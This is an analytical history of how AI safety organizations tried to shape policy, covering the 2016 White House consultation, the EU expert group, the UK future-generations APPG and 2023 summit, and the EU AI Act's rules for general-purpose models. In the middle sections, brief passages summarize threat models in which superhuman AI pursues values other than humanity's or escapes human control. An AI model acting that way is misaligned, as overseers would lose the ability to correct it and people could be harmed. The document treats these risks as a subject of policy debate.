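MIRI called the result "very promising" and thought the recommendations on general AI were reasonable. The White House recommended research funding and restraint, the main things the safety organizations had asked for, although the sentence about "little impact" sounds like a rejection. FLI's two firmer requests were unsuccessful.

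The submissions probably made little difference. The White House held a workshop on AI safety and control on 27 June, the day the request appeared in the government's official journal, so officials were interested in the subject before they had read any answers. They also discussed the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. FHI and FLI had cited that paper, but so had Google and its sister company X, whose recommendation probably influenced officials at least as much.

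According to MIRI, officials also cited one of its papers, on the history of predictions about AI. This is clearer evidence that they used its work, though a paper on how poor those predictions have been could also support sceptics. At about the same time, President Obama told *Wired* that there was "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. He added that he and his colleagues had all talked to people like Elon Musk, who could reach officials without answering a public consultation. Obama left office three months later, so his officials had little time to act on their own advice.

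### The European expert group

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to produce ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of CSER and FLI, was a member, but one safety advocate among 52 members could not expect to decide much. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies and three from industry associations, together half the group. Ten represented organizations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were experts in ethics.

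One of the four was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their proposed list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organizations, gave a similar account and named the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, as one of those responsible. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

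The drafts support part of this story, because the group softened its red lines before the public consultation. The law firm Freshfields noted that an earlier leaked version had contained red lines, while the draft that the group published in December 2018 had only "critical concerns", on which members had not agreed. The public consultation on that draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

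Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, warning that AI systems might eventually become independent of people or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger considered this very unlikely but thought the group should not ignore it. Klöver and Fanta report that two other members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group cut it but noted in a footnote to the final guidelines, published in April 2019, that some members took such risks seriously and many others found them unrealistic.

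Metzinger blamed industry for the weakness of the guidelines. He had good grounds to do so in the case of the red lines, because companies might lose money if Europe banned face recognition. But the people who threatened to resign over long-term risks were academics, and companies had little to fear from a paragraph about machines that nobody could build. The safety organizations' concerns failed here because other experts thought them unscientific. Many AI researchers had told the House of Lords much the same thing the year before.

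The section may also have been easier to dismiss because it combined conscious machines with very capable ones. Soares had kept the two apart in his answer to the White House. In slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019), a philosopher of mind, again listed artificial consciousness and general AI among the issues the guidelines had not resolved.

Most of what is known about these arguments comes from members who lost them. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, partly supports his account and acknowledged that none of their text survived. Haggstrom shared Metzinger's disappointment, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but neither man dismissed the guidelines altogether. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called them "a compromise of which I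 am not proud" and also the best in the world on the subject. He also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because, he argued, only people can be trustworthy.

Metzinger used "ethics washing" to describe companies taking part in long debates about ethics to delay laws. The guidelines were voluntary, which suited such a strategy. The EU still passed the AI Act, which bans some forms of citizen scoring and face recognition, two of the subjects on his list.

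### Cambridge's claim about the White Paper

The Commission set out its plans for regulating AI in a White Paper on 19 February 2020. The University of Cambridge claimed that CSER had "a significant influence" on it, through two written submissions and extensive discussions with the expert group. Cambridge listed only a copy of CSER's own advice as evidence.

A copy of the advice can show what CSER asked for, but not what the Commission took from it. To show that, Cambridge needed a distinctive match between the advice and the Commission's proposal, and the case study doesn't identify one. The Commission proposed legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI, including suitable training data, record-keeping, robustness and human oversight. The expert group had already asked for robustness and human oversight in its guidelines, so if CSER had asked for them too, the resemblance would be only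 weak evidence that its advice influenced the Commission.

The discussions with the expert group are a more promising route, since the Commission had appointed the group to advise it. But Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reported that two of the group's members, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained two months after the White Paper came out that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. According to a summary by Peschl of the University of Vienna, they welcomed the emphasis on trustworthiness but found the ethical dimension almost absent.

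They were only two of the group's 52 members, and the Commission had clearly kept the group's favourite word. CSER may well have influenced a paragraph somewhere, but if members of the official group felt ignored, an outside centre that had talked to the group needs better evidence than its own letter to claim "significant" influence.

### Finland and the United Nations

Finland went further than the White House or the Commission by asking for advice on existential risk itself. Its foreign ministry commissioned *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, published in 2017 by the Global Priorities Project, the joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The report's three main recommendations were that countries develop rules for research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), plan and practise together for severe engineered pandemics, and build international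 support for reducing existential risk. None was specifically about AI.

Cambridge claims that CSER inspired Finland to commission the report. It lists a testimonial from a professor of international relations at Tampere University, who may have known how the idea arose, but an official at the ministry would have been more likely to know. FHI wrote in its 2016 response to the White House that it had informally advised the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore in the past year. FHI was also one of the two organizations behind the report, so it seems at least as likely a source of the idea as CSER, though both centres could have encouraged the same officials. Cambridge does not claim that Finland changed any policy as a result.

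In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to suggest how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology, including AI. Researchers from CSER and GovAI sent it a joint submission. By CSER's account, the panel received 108 submissions and chose six, including theirs, to be presented at an online meeting. This was a much more selective form of access than being one of 161 names in a White House file. The organizers might have chosen the submission for its argument, because they wanted a university on the programme, or simply because they recognized the name of Cambridge.

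In its 2019 report, the panel recommended that people should be able to explain the decisions of AI systems, remain accountable for them, and not leave life-and-death decisions to machines. By then, campaigners against autonomous weapons had been making the last demand for years, and explanation and accountability were among the most common themes in lists of AI principles. The panel could therefore have reached all three recommendations without hearing from CSER or GovAI.

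FLI obtained a longer-lasting role as a "champion" of the panel's AI recommendations, together with the governments of France and Finland. It helped lead discussions about how to carry out the recommendations, which let it raise its concerns repeatedly. But a champion had no power to make any country act. In his June 2020 roadmap, Guterres said that he intended to create an advisory body on AI. He did not do so until October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, when many governments had their own reasons to want one.

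## New research centres, parliamentary groups and careers in government

Besides asking for particular policies, AI safety organizations founded new institutions and encouraged people to take up policy careers. The effects of this work are slow to appear and hard to assess, because someone may influence a decision years after leaving the centre that trained them.

### GovAI and its research agenda

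According to GovAI, Dafoe founded a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016, a year before he started the Oxford programme that became GovAI. By the end of 2018, the Oxford programme had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and it had received $276,000 from FLI. Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $600,000.

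The group's founding document, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), was a list of research questions. Dafoe distinguished AI safety, which studies how to build AI, from AI governance, which studies the institutions in which people build and use it. He divided governance into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and "ideal governance", meaning the arrangements people would choose if they could.

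To show why the subject was urgent, he imagined a leading laboratory that expects, after a big push lasting 6 to 24 months, to reach superhuman ability in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research itself. It doesn't know which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out in advance what to advise the laboratory and governments, and how to keep rivals from racing. He described four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

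- Rulers could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship very hard to remove.
- Great powers could go to war because AI offered an advantage to whoever struck first, or because a crisis escalated faster than people could manage.
- Developers could build superhuman systems that did not share human values.
- Competition could force everyone to keep giving up things they valued in order to stay powerful.

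Only the third requires AI to pursue the wrong goals, so solving the technical problem would leave the other three. Dafoe went further and called the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with all of them. "Sufficient" seems too strong, since good institutions can't guarantee that developers will find a technical solution.

GovAI writes that the agenda "helped define and shape" the field. That is plausible because the field had so few people, though the agenda also reflected what they already thought. Dafoe wrote it for readers who prioritized extreme risks, and he thanked Amodei, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, as well as Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

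### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. A University of Oxford case study put the funder's total commitments on AI risk since 2015 at $114.8 million. That total should include the CSET grant, which would make up nearly half of it. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, brought CSET's total from Open Philanthropy to $101.92 million. CSET lists the last grant as $42 million and its total funding as more than $100 million.

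Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why it funded CSET. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials were often too concerned with staying technologically ahead. A country that is ahead can still have an accident, and a race for superiority could make accidents more likely. Open Philanthropy also expected governments to intervene more in AI as it improved, and wanted them to have good advice when they did. CSET also planned to prepare its staff and students for important policy jobs.

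CSET had credibility that MIRI had lacked. Its first director was Jason Matheny, the former head of IARPA who had attended Asilomar. Open Philanthropy described eight founding team members, including Matheny, and five of them had held posts in intelligence, defence, diplomacy or homeland security. Helen Toner, by contrast, joined after working at Open Philanthropy and then studying Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate.

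Open Philanthropy worried that the risks of advanced AI might be too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice yet, and that drawing attention to AI and security could lead to premature regulation. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which the US Congress had created in 2018. In 2021, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, the commission warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and called for a national effort to win the global race. That was close to the attitude Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would correct. Matheny was only one commissioner, and the report might have been more hawkish without him, but it shows how little one sympathetic member may change.

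### The parliamentary groups

An all-party parliamentary group in Britain is an informal association of MPs and peers interested in a subject. It has no formal powers, and charities or companies often pay for its staff. Students at Cambridge set one up for future generations in October 2017, following a recommendation in a paper by students there.

*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018, reprinted 2024) compared how several countries represent people not yet born. Hungary's commissioner for future generations could go to court and pursued over 200 substantive cases a year, but a new government sharply reduced the office's powers after about four years. Israel's commission could comment on bills and closed after its first five-year term. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which began in 1993, had little formal power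 and lasted longest. Jones and her co-authors thought the committee had enough power to matter but not enough to provoke a serious challenge. They recommended that Britain start with an all-party group and later turn it into a select committee.

The group launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018, with the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and 17 other MPs and peers, according to CSER (2018). Hanton (2018) reported in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* that Martin Rees warned of biological, cyber and AI risks in his opening speech.

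The University of Cambridge claims that CSER researchers created the group on the basis of the paper. CSER's own announcement credited students, but Natalie Jones, the paper's lead author, was both a doctoral student and a CSER affiliate, and she helped set up the group. Because she wrote the recommendation and helped carry it out, there is little doubt that the paper led to the group. This claim of counterfactual influence is much better than most in the Cambridge case studies, although creating the group needed no decision by the government.

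Most evidence of what the group then achieved comes from its staff. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, counted 108 members in June 2021, up from 80 a year earlier. They reported spending about £63,500 over 13 months on the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff, and estimated that the group achieved one important policy success for roughly every £35,000. They also called attribution "incredibly difficult" because so many organizations ask for the same changes, which makes that estimate hard to rely on.

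They advised other campaigners to seek changes that persuasion could bring about, and to avoid working on those that would happen anyway. The two are difficult to tell apart from outside, because a minister who readily accepts a proposal may have needed only a little persuasion, or none.

The group's most visible campaign was for a bill to make governments consider future generations. Lord Bird, who became co-chair in 2019 and led the campaign, told Cambridge that it would not have started without CSER's work. But the government declined to support the first draft, and Brian and Hilton acknowledged that bills like this one, introduced by individual members, rarely become law. AI was also a small part of the group's work by then, and none of the headings under which Brian and Hilton recorded staff time was specifically about it.

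The APPG for Future Generations discussed AI at a joint meeting with the all-party group on AI, almost certainly on 19 July 2018. The Future Generations group's *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* gives the year as 2017, but that is three months before that group existed. CSER called the date a Thursday, which fits 2018 but not 2017, and one speaker mentioned the *Malicious Use* report, which came out in February 2018.

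Bostrom was much blunter there than he had been with the House of Lords nine months earlier. He said there was a real chance of general AI within a few decades, and that such systems would almost certainly harm humanity eventually if people could not control them. He also warned about arms races and the mistreatment of digital minds. Edward Felten, a former White House technology official, disagreed. He expected a series of small shocks from specialized systems, and thought people were more likely to lose control by building systems too complicated to understand than by having machines seize it.

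Shahar Avin of CSER argued that governments could regulate computer hardware more easily than algorithms, which spread too freely, because hardware is physical and unevenly distributed. But governments didn't know what people were using the hardware for. Regulating AI through computing power later became a serious proposal, though there is no sign that the idea came from this meeting.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected to Bostrom's remark that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years. In notes on the meeting, she called this "false and drives me insane", because engineers had worked on safety-critical software for decades and she had written her doctorate on such systems. She was right about the history, but Bostrom could accept her correction without changing his conclusion, because most of that work dealt with malfunctions and he was worried about machines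 that successfully carry out the wrong task.

The University of Oxford claims influence on the AI group itself. The group quoted Dafoe's remark that AI "is both" a national and an international issue, then recommended treating it as both and mapping other countries' practices. The quotation shows that its members listened to him, but the meeting's subject was "International Perspective and Exemplars", so the group would probably have recommended looking abroad no matter who spoke.

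### Where people went

At the end of his 2017 talk, Dafoe said the field needed "virtually every skill set" and referred his audience to a career guide for AI policy. GovAI reports that its alumni have since gone into government, think tanks including CSET and RAND, and AI companies including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't say how many went to each, so its summary doesn't show how often the training led to a government job.

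The best-documented moves by individuals were to companies. Dafoe became Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind where, according to his *Select Recorded Talks*, he oversees tests for dangerous capabilities as well as policy. Miles Brundage had already moved from FHI to OpenAI. People in these jobs can influence decisions that no outside researcher sees, but their employers have a commercial interest in those decisions.

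Careers in government are also ambiguous evidence of a centre's influence. Someone who cared enough about AI to apply to GovAI might have gone into government without it. In that case, the centre's contribution would be what its training added or how much sooner they got there.

### The 2023 summit and the AI Safety Institute

The British government's sudden interest in AI safety in 2023 is the most important test of this indirect route. Ritchie and colleagues give the order of events:

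| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | A government white paper calls specific regulation of models like ChatGPT premature; FLI publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| Spring 2023 | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on British AI capability and adoption |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind meet the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
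| June 2023 | Sunak announces a summit; the taskforce turns to safety under a new leader, Ian Hogarth |
| November 2023 | The summit meets at Bletchley Park; the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

The British government probably would not have changed its approach to advanced AI without ChatGPT. Researchers had been warning Parliament about the technology since at least 2016, and the government had done little in response. But ChatGPT doesn't explain the change by itself. Ministers were still resisting new rules four months after its release, and Britain called the first AI safety summit even though other governments had seen the same chatbot.

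The companies seem the most likely to have prompted the summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the companies' leaders discussed existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international meeting. He announced one the following month. A summit also suited the companies because it committed them to very little. In 2018, the Lords AI committee had proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, but nothing came of it until the companies took up a similar idea.

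However, the company lobbying was connected to the safety organizations' earlier work. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all been at Asilomar, and Amodei had co-written the *Malicious Use* report. They told Sunak much the same things about extinction that FHI had been saying for years. They may have reached their views on their own, but the organizations had helped make those views respectable.

Sunak also had his own reasons. He had connections in Silicon Valley, wanted economic growth, and saw a role for Britain after Brexit. He hoped to make the country "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of AI safety regulation. The remark suggests that Britain's expertise was part of the attraction. The Oxford and Cambridge centres had supplied some of that expertise, along with DeepMind and the universities' computer scientists.

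The most direct link to the safety organizations is Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed FLI's pause letter that March. His signature is evidence that he agreed with FLI but not that FLI persuaded him, and he had written his own warning against a race to build general AI. The term "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models, is another link. Markus Anderljung, one of GovAI's first project managers, co-wrote a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, and the government renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce. However, leading companies were also using the word "frontier", and Anderljung and two others wrote the history that records its spread.

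The government would therefore probably have done something about AI in 2023 without any of these organizations. Their earlier work is more likely to have affected what the government did. The £100 million was originally meant to make Britain competitive, and people who already had a worked-out account of extreme risks could offer ministers a different use for it.

The summit produced a declaration on the risks of frontier AI with 29 signatories, including the United States and China, and a plan for governments and companies to test models together. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had more public money than its American or European counterparts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it moved "as quickly as a tech startup". As a co-author of the *Malicious Use* report, he was sympathetic to the institute, but he also knew how well it worked because he ran a company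 whose models it tested.

Sunak did not regulate the AI companies. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by July 2025 it had not introduced them.

### The criticism of funder-backed networks

Open Philanthropy paid for much of this, funding FHI, GovAI and CSET. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI and CSET in turn. The parliamentary group for future generations had other donors, but from the same circle. It received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. An official who consulted several of these bodies might think their opinions were independent, although their funders had chosen them partly because they shared the same concern.

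According to Ritchie and colleagues, critics of frontier regulation feared that it would centralize power and direct effort toward speculative risks. Critics also complained that rich donors' worries drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination. A Lords committee reached a similar view in 2024, finding the government too focused on existential risk.

The funders and centres have some good replies. Open Philanthropy published the size of its CSET grant and its doubts about the grant. It feared premature regulation, so it was hardly funding CSET to bring about a crackdown. GovAI also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy, and argues that many of AI's risks have overlapping solutions. That is true of some measures, such as independent testing, but less true of others. A test for whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't show whether a bank's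 software treats applicants fairly. Publishing the grants lets officials allow for the donors' views, but it doesn't fund people with different views.

The claim that extreme risks crowded out work on discrimination is weak for the years before 2023, when extreme risks were the neglected subject in British policy. It is stronger afterwards, at least for ministers' attention. The taskforce's £100 million had been meant for AI capability and adoption, so the turn to safety took money from industrial policy, not from work on discrimination.

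## General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law on AI that contained no rules for general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute campaigned to add some and published its own draft clauses. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 puts duties on every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe.

### Why the Commission left general-purpose AI out

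The Commission wanted to regulate AI according to its intended use, an approach it had outlined in its 2020 White Paper. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and to set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in fields such as education, employment, policing and migration. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, puts the share of AI systems that would be high-risk at 10 to 15%. Most others would face few rules or none.

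This approach depends on knowing what a system is for. FLI contrasted a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs with one that looks for potholes. Each has one purpose, and an official can decide how risky that purpose is. But GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write advertisements, translate text or rank job applicants, and OpenAI didn't have to choose one of these uses.

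Schyns quotes Council minutes showing that the Commission had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". On that view, a company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have to meet the high-risk requirements, and OpenAI would not. But some of those requirements concern the quality of the training data, and only OpenAI knew exactly what it had trained GPT-3 on.

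The Commission can propose EU laws but can't pass them. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament each amend the proposal separately. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet in private "trilogues". As Boine and Rolnick (2023) explain in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, the institutions have to agree on one text before the final vote. A different government chairs the Council every six months and drafts its compromises. Slovenia held the chair in late 2021, France in early 2022 and the Czech Republic in late 2022. This process gave FLI several chances to get its clause into the law and its opponents several chances to remove it.

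### FLI's first paper and the Slovenian draft

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. FLI wanted a "complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses", according to *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, a set of reading notes on the paper. It also wanted companies to assess foreseeable misuse, and it wanted protection for whistleblowers. Its boldest request was to let a European AI board change the Act on its own. CSER researchers and their colleagues sent the Commission a separate response the same month (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*).

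In October, Slovenia asked the other governments for written comments on the first 29 articles. Eighteen replied, according to the Council of the EU's progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Slovenia used their comments to prepare a partial redraft for a meeting on 30 November. The redraft included a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI.

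Under Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who gave the system a high-risk purpose, or built it into a high-risk product, would count as the provider and take on a provider's duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) and the Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* both described this as an exclusion.

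They were right about developers, because the article gave developers no duties. It may have changed little in practice, since a system without a high-risk purpose had no high-risk duties under the Commission's draft either. But it removed any doubt that developers were exempt and left their customers with the whole burden of compliance. Slovenia justified this by saying that a developer might have little or no influence over whether someone else's product complied. That is true of how a customer uses the model, but the customer has just as little influence over how the developer trained it.

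If FLI's August paper influenced Slovenia at all, the result was the opposite of what FLI wanted. Still, the bill now addressed general-purpose AI by name, which made it easier for others to propose duties for it.

### The French draft

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded in March 2022 with *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which proposed three new articles, numbered 4a to 4c. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) repeated the proposals that May. In the May paper, FLI argued that one flaw in a popular model could spread to hundreds of products. It cited GPT-3's bias against Muslims, and objected to making small European firms responsible for systems built by large American and Chinese companies. The paper didn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and a trade official could accept its arguments without any view on the long-term future.

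On 13 May 2022 France circulated a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). It deleted Article 52a and gave duties to the developer of any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose.

| FLI's request | French draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Required | Taken |
| The other high-risk requirements, "to the fullest extent possible" | Risk management, data quality, documentation and most information duties required, but not record-keeping or human oversight | Mostly taken |
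| Assessment of foreseeable misuse | Developers must consider possible high-risk uses | Altered |
| Safety information for customers | Required, with protection for trade secrets | Taken |
| Regular checks for new risks | Monitoring after sale required | Taken |
| Assessment by an outside body before sale | Developers assess themselves | Refused |
| Developers and the companies that adapt their systems can both be providers | Each has its own duties | Taken in substance |

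France also added two exceptions that FLI had not asked for, one for small and medium-sized companies and one for any developer that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The second would apply only if the developer excluded those uses in good faith and had no "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Almost any developer of a popular chatbot has reason to expect some misuse, so a strict regulator would rarely allow this exception, while a lenient one might accept a sentence in the manual.

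The most important of FLI's rejected proposals was third-party assessment, which FLI believed would "guarantee" that these systems were accurate, robust and secure. That claim was too strong, because assessors need accepted tests, and few existed for large language models in 2022. But without outside assessment, Europe had to rely on self-assessment by the companies it was trying to regulate.

Jones (2022) announced in the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that "France backs major FLI position". This was accurate about the principle, and didn't quite claim that FLI had persuaded France. The only meeting Jones described from just before the draft was a workshop for assistants in the European Parliament, who do not write the Council's texts.

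### The companies' objections

At a Council meeting on 17 May, some governments welcomed the French draft, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law altogether. The Commission now agreed that the law should cover it.

Google had begun objecting before the draft appeared. Schyns reports that Google vice-president Marian Croak argued at a Google-sponsored conference in April 2022 that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. Google thought the companies that adapted a model for a high-risk task should comply instead. It later complained to the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers. Microsoft told the Czech government, which took over the chair in July, that there was "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, arguing that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool was for.

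That September, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a statement from industry associations, called the French draft a "fundamental departure" from the law's original objective. The same month, the US government sent the Czechs an unofficial paper warning that full risk-management duties for every developer would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible".

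The companies had a point about requirements that depend on use. OpenAI could not measure how often a hiring tool wrongly rejected applicants before anyone had built the tool. But the developer is responsible for a model's security, its known flaws and the contents of its training data, however customers use it. Small companies also had reason to side with FLI. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Schyns that large companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign an industry letter against the French proposal. The alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for small firms.

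The Czech Presidency of the EU Council looked for a compromise. In late September, Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* reported on a new draft text on the Commission's role. That October, civil society groups sent a letter on general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists among the institute's key documents on the law.

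Under the Council's December 2022 position, some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had studied the effects, consulted and written a further legal act. Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half. FLI had wanted the requirements to apply immediately.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". The companies got a delay, though several had asked for exclusion. But governments often put off decisions when they disagree, and these governments had disagreed in May, before most of the letters and papers arrived. The claim that lobbying caused the delay should be held to the same standard as FLI's claim about France.

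### Parliament after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. Members of the European Parliament had already filed thousands of amendments to the bill. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal group, Renew, would have required the original developer to meet only the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements. The centre-right proposed a limited conformity assessment.

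The conservative ECR group returned to the Slovenian exclusion. In its amendment, as Schyns quotes it, general-purpose systems "shall not, by themselves only, make those systems subject" to the regulation. The sentence makes little sense because its subject is the systems, whereas the subject in Article 52a was the act of selling or using them. This error is nearly conclusive evidence of copying. No comparable evidence links FLI's clauses to the French draft.

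In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify AI that could write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Lobbyists responded at once, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 67 reported meetings with MEPs about AI that month, more than in any other month that year. MEPs reported 277 such meetings up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, recalled that OpenAI showed her ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft's ethics staff wanted voluntary commitments.

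FLI was not among the ten organizations with the most reported meetings in an earlier count, which ended in January 2023. Google led with 28, followed by the European consumer organization BEUC with 18. These counts are only a rough measure of access, because most MEPs and their assistants did not have to report their meetings when the campaign group collected the earlier figures.

FLI also had allies from a different tradition. In 2023 Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and four others published a brief arguing that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt from the Act. MediaWell reports that more than 50 people and institutions signed it. Gebru, whom Google had dismissed over a paper on the harms of large language models, was much more concerned with present harm than with superintelligence. She and FLI wanted the same clause for different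 reasons, so MEPs who distrusted either of them could still hear the case for it from someone else.

Parliament settled its position in June 2023, adding a new category of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Under Article 28b, their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that the output came from AI and publish a summary of their copyrighted training material. Parliament did not treat the models as high-risk by default. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that this was much narrower than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose AI.

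### The trilogues and the December deal

Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out FLI's requests for the trilogues in *FLI Position Paper*. They supported most of Article 28b but wanted it to cover all general-purpose systems, not only foundation models. Otherwise, they argued, a developer might keep its model away from European businesses for a while to avoid the extra duties. They again asked for outside assessment and also proposed a "know your customer" rule, like the one for banks, requiring developers to check what their business customers were doing with a model. They noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had already supported versions of this idea.

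The companies had stepped up their own efforts. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, but later took this back. Google asked governments to limit the rules to high-risk uses of the most capable foundation models. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions, formatted like the document the negotiators were using.

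By October the negotiators were considering tiers, with the heaviest duties for "very capable foundation models", including regular outside vetting. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would be in the top tier. Microsoft agreed that the law should focus on the most capable models and wanted it to leave out the rest. Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier.

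France then changed sides. The duties it proposed in 2022 would have fallen almost entirely on foreign companies, but in May 2023 three French researchers launched Mistral AI, which raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the planned rules in effect prohibited European language models. Germany also had a developer, Aleph Alpha. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models that autumn, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. FLI's argument that the rules would protect European firms from American ones had worked better before Europe had prominent developers.

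France's own 2022 draft would probably have exempted Mistral, which had 18 employees, until the company outgrew the limits for small and medium-sized businesses. So the French government's position by then differed greatly from the text that FLI had celebrated.

The rules for foundation models were still unresolved when officials prepared for the last trilogue. The Council of the EU told governments that both sides wanted to share responsibility more fairly along the supply chain, but through different articles. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, exempted developers of open models from most of the duties if they published the weights. This suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly. The negotiators reached a deal two days after the date of the proposal, and the final draft, the *Proposal for a Regulation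 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), followed in January.

### What the Act requires

The final Act applies to general-purpose *models*, not just to the products that companies build with them. Under Article 53, every developer of such a model must do four things:

- Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and comply with the law.
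- Have a policy for respecting EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of what it trained the model on.

Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 also requires any developer whose model poses a systemic risk to assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

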